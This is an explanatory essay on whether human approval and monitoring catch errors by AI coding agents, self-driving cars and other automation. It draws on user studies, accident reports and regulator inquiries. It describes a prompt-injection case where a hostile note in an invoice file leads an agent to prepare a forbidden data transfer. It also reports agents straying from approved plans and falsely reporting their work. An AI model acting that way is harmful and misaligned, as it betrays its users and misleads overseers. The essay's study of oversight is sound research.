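American contract law starts from a different concern, whether a deal made by a machine is valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no person knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

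Under these statutes, a buyer in America can't escape an automated order by showing that nobody reviewed it. In Europe, by contrast, an automated refusal of credit can give the applicant a right to human review. The American rule protects the seller, who can't know whether a person looked at the order, and gives users a strong reason to set limits in advance.

The 1999 act protects people from some mistakes. Someone who orders ten lamps instead of one through a shop's automated form can cancel if the form gave no chance to correct the error, and if they promptly report it, haven't used the lamps and return them. But the rule covers errors people make themselves when using someone else's program. If the buyer's agent misreads the request and orders ten, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake, the seller's returns policy or the agent maker's terms. Card payments and driving have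 their own rules.

The drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. They also expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. Neither statute settles when an order binds a user whose agent ignored instructions. A mandate would be useful evidence of what the user allowed, but a seller who never saw it could argue that there was no reason to doubt the order.

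## Do people catch mistakes when they are asked to approve?

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to catch errors, and a European court can cut the compensation of a user who shares the blame for an accident. Both rules make sense only if people who approve an action had a fair chance of noticing what was wrong with it. In 2026 several research teams tested whether people notice problems in approval prompts from software agents. People caught three-quarters of the harmful requests in one test and about one in seven in another.

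### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic ran the largest test and published it in August 2026, in the article that announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the tester saw an approval prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

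The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the checker allowed.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

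Requiring approval from both the checker and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone. Adding the person raises detection by about half a percentage point, but the person has to answer every prompt in the session. At their average rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the checker missed, but they refused only six, so some commands were probably hard for both.

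Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the two groups, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

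### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers had nothing to lose by deleting a stranger's files in a test environment, so some may have seen the danger and approved anyway, assuming it didn't matter. The vendor recorded their clicks but not what they noticed. The testers also didn't know the project, so they couldn't tell which files somebody would miss.

The experiment tested only one type of mistake, an obviously dangerous command. A checker designed to stop destructive commands should do well at this. A sensible command aimed at the wrong folder might be harder for the checker to catch and easier for the person who set up the folders. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands each side refused, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The checker's low rate of false alarms on employees' work suggests that blocking too many harmless commands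 is not a serious problem, but that test used different data.

The gap is so large that Anthropic's commercial interest alone is unlikely to have produced it, but the direction of the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

People did much better in another test where nothing was at stake, so low stakes are not the whole explanation either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant for a day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the job and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the excessive ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took about eight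 seconds per decision.

The setup differed from Anthropic's experiment in several ways. Plain sentences described each action, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants' only job was to judge the requests, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code. More than a third of the requests were excessive, so participants soon learned that they sometimes needed to refuse, while somebody who has approved forty harmless commands in a row has learned to keep approving.

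The 59.6% also depends on what counts as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant make an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who is glad of the call hasn't made a mistake by allowing it, so the figure probably understates how well people protected what they cared about.

### Harm in real sessions

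Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second scale separated harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own.

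Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm (severity 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Customers chose the mode themselves, and auto mode was still an optional preview, so this was not a randomized test. Cautious people may have kept manual approval for the work that worried them most, such as changes to live systems, and that work would produce more serious harm even under good review. Alternatively, the people who kept manual approval may have been more careful than average, which would make manual approval look more effective than it is.

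Counting only flagged sessions could also make automatic approval look safer than manual approval when it isn't. Suppose the safety system flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 automatic ones, perhaps because blocked actions make a flag more likely. Serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, making manual approval slightly safer. Readers can't rule this out without the number of sessions behind each percentage. The figures do show that serious harm gets past people who approve actions by hand, which the laboratory test could not show because no actions ran.

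### Fatigue, trust or haste

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the prompts they approve are harmless, so their settings are more revealing than their approval rate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. These users had chosen not to see some or all prompts, which is a different problem from judging them badly.

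Reviewers may also approve more often because the agent has proved reliable. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of people who review code written by agents, tries to separate habituation from justified trust. Reviewers approved more over time and wrote 28% fewer comments on the code. The paper argues that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely, so the drop in comments suggests habit. This inference isn't very strong, because someone with good evidence that an agent is reliable also has reason to spend less time on its work. The paper concedes that part of the decline may be rational. To distinguish habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many errors got past the reviewers before and after their behavior changed.

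In interviews, software practitioners give a third reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may approve repeatedly because they are under pressure to deliver or need to keep moving, rather than because their trust is growing. If so, a tool that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking will treat approvals given in a hurry as preferences.

People are also bad at noticing their own lapses. In a preliminary study with 12 participants, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having paid less attention to an agent but might not notice it as it happened. Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement, although some arrangements stopped far fewer excessive actions than others. A company therefore can't rely on asking its staff whether they are still reviewing properly.

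Fewer prompts should help if fatigue is the main cause, but in Yan's study, a small test of this, the groups that saw fewer prompts did no better. In one group, an automatic reviewer approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. This group approved 46% of the excessive actions, while the people who answered all 18 prompts approved 40%. A third group wrote standing rules first and mostly chose to be asked. They saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. That figure is the least reliable, because their own rules determined which actions they saw. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so we can learn little from the study about how people respond to the fiftieth prompt.

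### What the person sees

An approval prompt from a coding agent usually shows a command, but it is often hard to tell from a command what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents damaged or leaked files, or could have. Gaps in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports had both causes).

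One of their examples is a request to replace a single word in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about that whole type of edit. Short commands can be just as obscure. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything inside the script.

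We can't tell from these reports how often approval works, because people post about the commands that wrecked their files and not about the ones they refused. The reports do show two different failures. In 80 cases the user had turned prompts off, so better prompts would not have helped, except perhaps by giving the user less reason to turn them off.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improved prompts could help. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A hostile note in one document makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the email tool, and the file has an ordinary name, so only the file's history reveals that sending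 it breaks the user's instruction.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about such requests, half of them harmful. Twenty people used each of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
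| The same, with the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. On the last screen, reviewers read one sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and they had to compare this with the instruction themselves. Adding that sentence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could plausibly be zero. When the harm depended on a chain of several files, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests when shown the log and seven of 30 when shown the consequence.

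The better screens also made people refuse more harmless requests and took twice as long. At 33 seconds each, approving forty actions in a session would take 22 minutes. The improvement is likely to shrink outside the laboratory, because half the requests in the study were harmful, which would keep people alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

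*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared designs for approval prompts and found that plans and file comparisons give people the most information to judge by, while the most common kind, a single command on one line, gives the least.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to show people what an agent has changed instead of asking them to predict it. The system lets the agent work on files but holds back every change until the user has reviewed the whole set. It also asks separately before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file. They tested it on 11 routine-looking commands that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Given a list of the effects, the agent found and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, and they stayed on hold for the user to reject. But a program answered the prompts,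 so the evaluation doesn't show whether people would have spotted those three.

### Three approvals at Citibank

Confusing approval screens caused expensive mistakes long before agents used them. In 2020 Citibank administered a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, most of it to repay the loan's entire principal.

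The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described how this happened. To carry out the transaction in Citibank's loan software, staff had to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. To divert it, they had to tick three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the internal account's number beside each. The contractor who entered the payment ticked only "principal". The bank required three people to sign off on such payments, so a second contractor checked the entry and a senior Citibank employee gave the final approval. All three thought that ticking "principal" was enough.

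The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but it didn't show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so a correct payment would presumably have triggered the same warning, and the staff had no reason to stop. The payment would have been much harder to approve if the warning had shown that $894 million was about to go out.

Some lenders gave the money back, and others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it, because Revlon owed them the money and they had no notice of the mistake. A federal appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. It noted that the loan wasn't due until 2023 and held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked whether the payment was a mistake.

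Three reviewers who each independently caught half of all errors would together miss only one in eight. At Citibank, the three reviewers had the same mistaken belief about what a box did, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing.

### Approving the plan instead

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but the rejection rates alone don't prove it. A user may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. A plan also contains many decisions. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would object to at least one step in about 39% of 16-step plans, so the same level of attention could produce both figures.

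Plans let people correct misunderstandings early, and some developers now focus their supervision on the planning stage. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) advises, "Write the definition of done before it starts." But it is less clear that reviewing plans leads to better results. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which they could edit and run in parts. This agent left them less to rework than one that started work immediately, and they liked it better, but the finished workbooks were not notably different. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

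*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that users who took part in planning sometimes made the plan worse. When users took part in execution, results clearly improved on only one task, where the assistant often picked the wrong travel itinerary and users could correct the choice. The plan for that task, to select an itinerary, was correct, and the mistake happened when the assistant carried it out.

A tidy account of an agent's steps can hide mistakes. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) showed people either a chat record or a diagram of what an agent had done. The diagram helped more clearly when the error was in the structure of the work. It helped little when the agent had accepted a made-up place in a CV as a real European location, because every step looked right and only the content was wrong.

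Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw the same problem with an agent that browses the web. In their first study, 12 people could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. Ten of 12 attempts at one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ended with a wrong answer. The team eventually built a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People then found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

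The agent may also depart from the plan after the person has approved it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find complaints about delegated work in 163,487 Reddit posts. Of the 6,623 failures it identified, 11.5% were departures from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and 10.3% were false reports of what the agent had done. These are shares of the complaints, so they don't measure how often agents stray. But agents do sometimes stray, so plan approval works only if something checks the later actions against the plan, and a person who checks every action is back to answering prompts.

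Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate the 23 kinds of failure they had found. Users rated failures as more serious when they expected them to be harder to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test whether users would notice the failures. Still, if the most serious failures are also the hardest to notice, approval prompts will be least useful for catching them.

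### When the person misses most errors

Under Horvitz's rule, a machine should ask when the answer is worth the interruption. Applying the rule requires knowing how often the person catches a mistake, which the experiments have now measured. The calculation below is not from Anthropic or any of the other researchers. It uses the invented payoffs from the earlier example, which are 1 for a right action, −9 for a wrong one, 0 for no action, and −0.1 for each question.

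Suppose the person refuses 13.6% of wrong actions and approves all the right ones. If p is the chance that the action is right, asking is worth

p − 9 × 0.864 × (1 − p) − 0.1

or 8.776p − 7.876. This is above zero when p is above 89.7%. Acting without asking is worth 10p − 9, which becomes the better choice when p is above 91.8%. Asking is therefore best only between about 90% and 92% confidence. With a person who caught every mistake, the range ran from 10% to about 99%.

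Even inside that narrow band, asking helps very little. At 90% confidence it is worth about 0.02, compared with 0.8 for a perfect reviewer. If reviewers catch less than about 11% of mistakes, asking is never the best choice with these payoffs, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts were well below that rate. Even if the penalty for a mistake is 99 instead of 9, asking is best only when confidence is between about 99.0% and 99.3%.

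The other studies give wider ranges, after allowing for the harmless requests that people refused.

| Reviewer | Wrong actions refused | Right actions approved | Asking is best between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 100% (assumed) | 90% and 92% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 100% (assumed) | Never |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 86% and 96% |
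| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 94.1% | 82% and 97% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 75% and 97% |

The last three rows are probably too favourable. They apply detection rates from tests in which 39% or 50% of the requests were wrong to agents that are right most of the time. They also use the same 0.1 for a question that takes 33 seconds as for one that takes 16. The table still suggests that designers should work on better screens, which widen the range in which a person's answer is worth having, rather than ask the same poor question more often, which does not.

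### A test that would settle it

Researchers who study prompts have mostly identified the missing experiment themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, but doesn't test, that previewing an action's effects improves people's decisions and not only their confidence, and that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session. Anthropic's experiment bears on the second idea but used only one kind of prompt. The smaller studies bear on the first but included far too many harmful requests.

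A decisive test would have participants work on their own projects and randomly assign each person to one of five arrangements: a bare prompt for each command, a prompt that shows the command's effects, one review of a plan, the automatic checker alone, or the checker and a person together. Occasionally, at random, the agent would appear to propose a harmful action, which the software would block if it were approved. The researchers would count the harmful actions approved and the harmless ones refused, and measure the time people spent. Some groups would see a planted action once in ten prompts and others once in 200, to show how much people's success at catching harmful actions depends on expecting them.

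This experiment would be large but feasible. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a reviewer who catches 14% of planted actions from one who catches 25% takes about 200 planted actions in each group. At one planted action per 200 prompts, that means 40,000 prompts, or about a thousand sessions of forty prompts each. A company that sells a coding agent has enough users for this, although an outside team should run the test. Participants would have to agree to it, and those who knew about the planted actions would watch more closely than usual, so the results would slightly overstate how well human reviewers do.

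If people who could see the effects still caught three-quarters of the planted actions when these were rare, Shneiderman's side of the argument would have the evidence it lacks, and the prompts would be at fault. If people caught one in seven whatever the screen showed, it would be hard to defend routinely asking a person to approve actions, even those that matter.

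## Can a person who only watches take over in time? Driving, ships and route guidance

Someone on the loop usually gets no signal of when to look, unlike someone answering an approval prompt. Pilots, sailors and drivers have often had to take over without such a signal, and investigators have examined many cases that ended in accidents.

### Slower decisions after a failure

People who leave a task to a machine become slower and less reliable at doing it themselves when the machine fails, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules.

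One experiment compared five arrangements, similar to steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People made every decision themselves, chose with a program's advice, approved its choice, could only veto its choice, or left it to decide alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. Those who had worked with partial automation were slowed less. Endsley and Kiris also tested situation awareness with questions about the task. People under full automation could still report the facts in front of them, but they understood less well what those facts meant for their goal. They had evidently looked at the information, so boredom and looking away can't fully explain this. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively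 working with information to passively receiving it.

The experiment used a simple computer task and measured delay and understanding rather than accidents. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates the result. In a faster control task, people did best when the machine carried out the actions, but they recovered worse when it failed. Letting the machine choose between options lowered people's workload and improved their situation awareness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deciding keeps people informed. The results of both studies indicate that someone who has handed over the whole task is badly placed to take it back, but they are less consistent about which part a person should keep.

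### A ship 17 miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The cable lay in the open where people sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice.

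Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate does not account for wind or current, which were both pushing the ship west. The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirping, then showed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a display about three inches across. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot's software did not detect the change, so the autopilot kept steering as if the positions were accurate.

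The ship drifted off its track by about half a mile an hour. The autopilot had an alarm that compared the receiver's position with its own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. But both figures now came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but took the coordinates from the same receiver. Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the crew checked it after the accident. One officer regarded it as a backup and didn't consult it. Another testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had cross-checked them properly.

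By the second evening there were several signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target roughly when and where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, and it was probably a different one, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights high on the port side, where there should have been open sea, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on the setting that silenced it in port.

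At 10.25 that night the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, but all of them testified that they never saw the abbreviations on the small screen from which they read coordinates for about 34 hours. They had reason to trust the receiver, which had been reliable for three and a half years. The NTSB described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop", and listed the crew's overreliance on automation, the company's poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's inaction among the probable causes. A loud alarm would probably have prevented the accident, so the case supports better warnings at least as strongly as more attentive watching. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator overseeing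 a faultless system might lose interest, and suggested automating the supervision as the next step.

### Who has to watch the road

Cars now raise the same problem at much higher speed. The terms for automated driving differ mainly in who must watch the road.

| Arrangement | Who watches the road | Who acts when the car can't cope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning | Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving |
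| Conditional automation | The car, on certain roads and in certain conditions | The driver, after the car asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| Driverless operation | The car, within a set area | The car, sometimes with advice from remote staff | Waymo's taxis |

These correspond to levels 2, 3 and 4 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering body, publishes for road vehicles. Simpler driver assistance, such as cruise control that only manages speed, is level 1. Brand names are a poor guide to a system's level. Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and follows a route through a city, but it counts as driver assistance because Tesla requires the driver to pay attention throughout.

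### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeovers in a simulator. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, then an alert sounds and the researchers time how long the person takes to brake or steer. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover, and slower when they were holding a phone or doing something that took their eyes off the road.

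At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers do so at their own pace with no emergency ahead, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers also needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control.

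Under United Nations rules for conditional automation, a car that asks the driver to take over must generally wait at least ten seconds before it starts its own emergency stop, and it must stop if the driver never responds. Ten seconds is ample for the average driver in these experiments but too short for the slowest, so the automatic stop is still needed.

Driver assistance gives no such allowance. The car's software may not detect a problem, in which case no alert sounds. The driver must then see the danger and realise that the car won't deal with it. The laboratory times are therefore a best case, since the participants had a clear signal and knew the experiment was about takeovers.

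### What investigators found at Tesla

America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in a long investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten in 19. Most of the drivers braked or steered less than a second before impact, or never did. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time, so slow reactions can't be the main explanation. These drivers were probably not looking, or expected the car to stop.

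NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It blamed a system that would operate almost anywhere but had weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 by sending them a software update with more warnings and controls. NHTSA opened a second inquiry within months, because updated cars were still crashing. It noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

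NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system relies on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when their view is impaired. In these crashes, the software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla judged that an update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also reported gaps in its data, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

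In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles* (2026). The newest published step appears to be a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA observes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had passed its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", since Tesla stopped using radar in 2021.

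The July request also covers a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American site Electrek. If that is right, the change made a warning of failing sensors easier to overlook, as on the *Royal Majesty*. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, mostly at junctions. It had more than 50 reports when it opened that inquiry in October 2025.

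The public can learn little from individual crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash on Route 55 that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same redactions in three more federal records. A system that was engaged didn't necessarily cause the crash. In another fatal case, covered by Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system. Because of the redactions, readers can't tell which of the other crashes were like that one.

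### Cameras that watch the driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Older systems use a sensor in the steering column to detect the small force of a hand on the wheel. Newer ones use a cabin camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then adds sounds or vibration, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system for a while.

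The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied how 20 volunteers adapted to cars with driver assistance over four weeks. By the end, drivers using a Volvo system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

A second study, which IIHS published in 2024, had 14 people drive a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, often just by nudging the wheel. Warnings escalated 64% less often after the first week.

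IIHS concluded from that fall that drivers had learned the sequence of warnings and how to do other things in the gaps, though a company could present it as evidence that the warnings work. Both readings can be true, because a driver who glances up every few seconds to avoid a warning sees more of the road than one who never looks up. But both studies were small, and neither could show whether monitoring prevents crashes. In the same year, IIHS gave its lowest grade to the safeguards of 11 of the 14 driver-assistance systems it rated.

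People also defeat the cameras. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese article relaying an NBC News investigation, reports dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Some owners covered the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wore sunglasses. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi complained that some cars respond to drowsiness by displaying a message to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving. He thought a tired driver could take it as a suggestion to turn the system on.

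Videos posted online can't show how common sleeping drivers are, but carmakers can choose how strict the monitoring is, and customers dislike nagging. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" among the improvements to driver monitoring in November 2026. The car drives faster in these profiles, so it travels further during every second that the driver looks away. Tesla may believe that the software now needs less supervision, since it claims that the new version handles critical cases 25 times better, but it doesn't explain in the notes how it measured this. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), so even a small effect on attention would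 matter.

Better driving software can be harder to watch over. Suppose an attentive driver has to correct a car once every 10 miles, and software a hundred times better reduces that to once every 1,000 miles, which for many people is about once a month. If drivers miss one correction in 100 with the first system and half of them with the second, they miss one every 1,000 miles with the first and one every 2,000 miles with the second. The better system is then only twice as safe, not a hundred times. These miss rates are invented, and researchers would need to measure the real ones.

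### Taxis with nobody to take over

Driverless taxis avoid the takeover problem because they don't expect passengers to take over. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

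Waymo, a sister company of Google and the largest American operator, still has staff who help its cars from a distance by answering occasional questions. A car that meets a confusing set of traffic cones, for example, can send a question about which lane is open, and a worker can pick an answer or suggest a path. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes and, according to Waymo, can reject the advice. Unlike a driver ready to take over, the worker doesn't have to react within seconds, because the car is supposed to be safe while it waits.

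A weakness of this arrangement is that many cars can need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests piled up, cars waiting at junctions blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. It later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

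Suppose a thousand cars each send a company's workers one question every 100 minutes, and each answer takes a minute. Ten workers can keep up. If a blackout makes each car send a question every five minutes, the company needs 200 workers.

Remote workers can also give wrong answers. According to a preliminary NTSB account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus's warning signals were active. The worker wrongly said no, and the car drove past. Remote staff can also do little when the system breaks down. On March 31, 2026, a fault in Wuhan left around a hundred taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the road, some with passengers inside.

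Driverless cars can still make mistakes that a driver might have caught. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a probe into claims that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* (2026). The evidence so far is one complaint, three social media reports and some videos. If the claims are true, passengers could not have slowed the cars down.

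The crash figures are nevertheless encouraging. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that, excluding motorways, Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo had counted 127 million driverless miles and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

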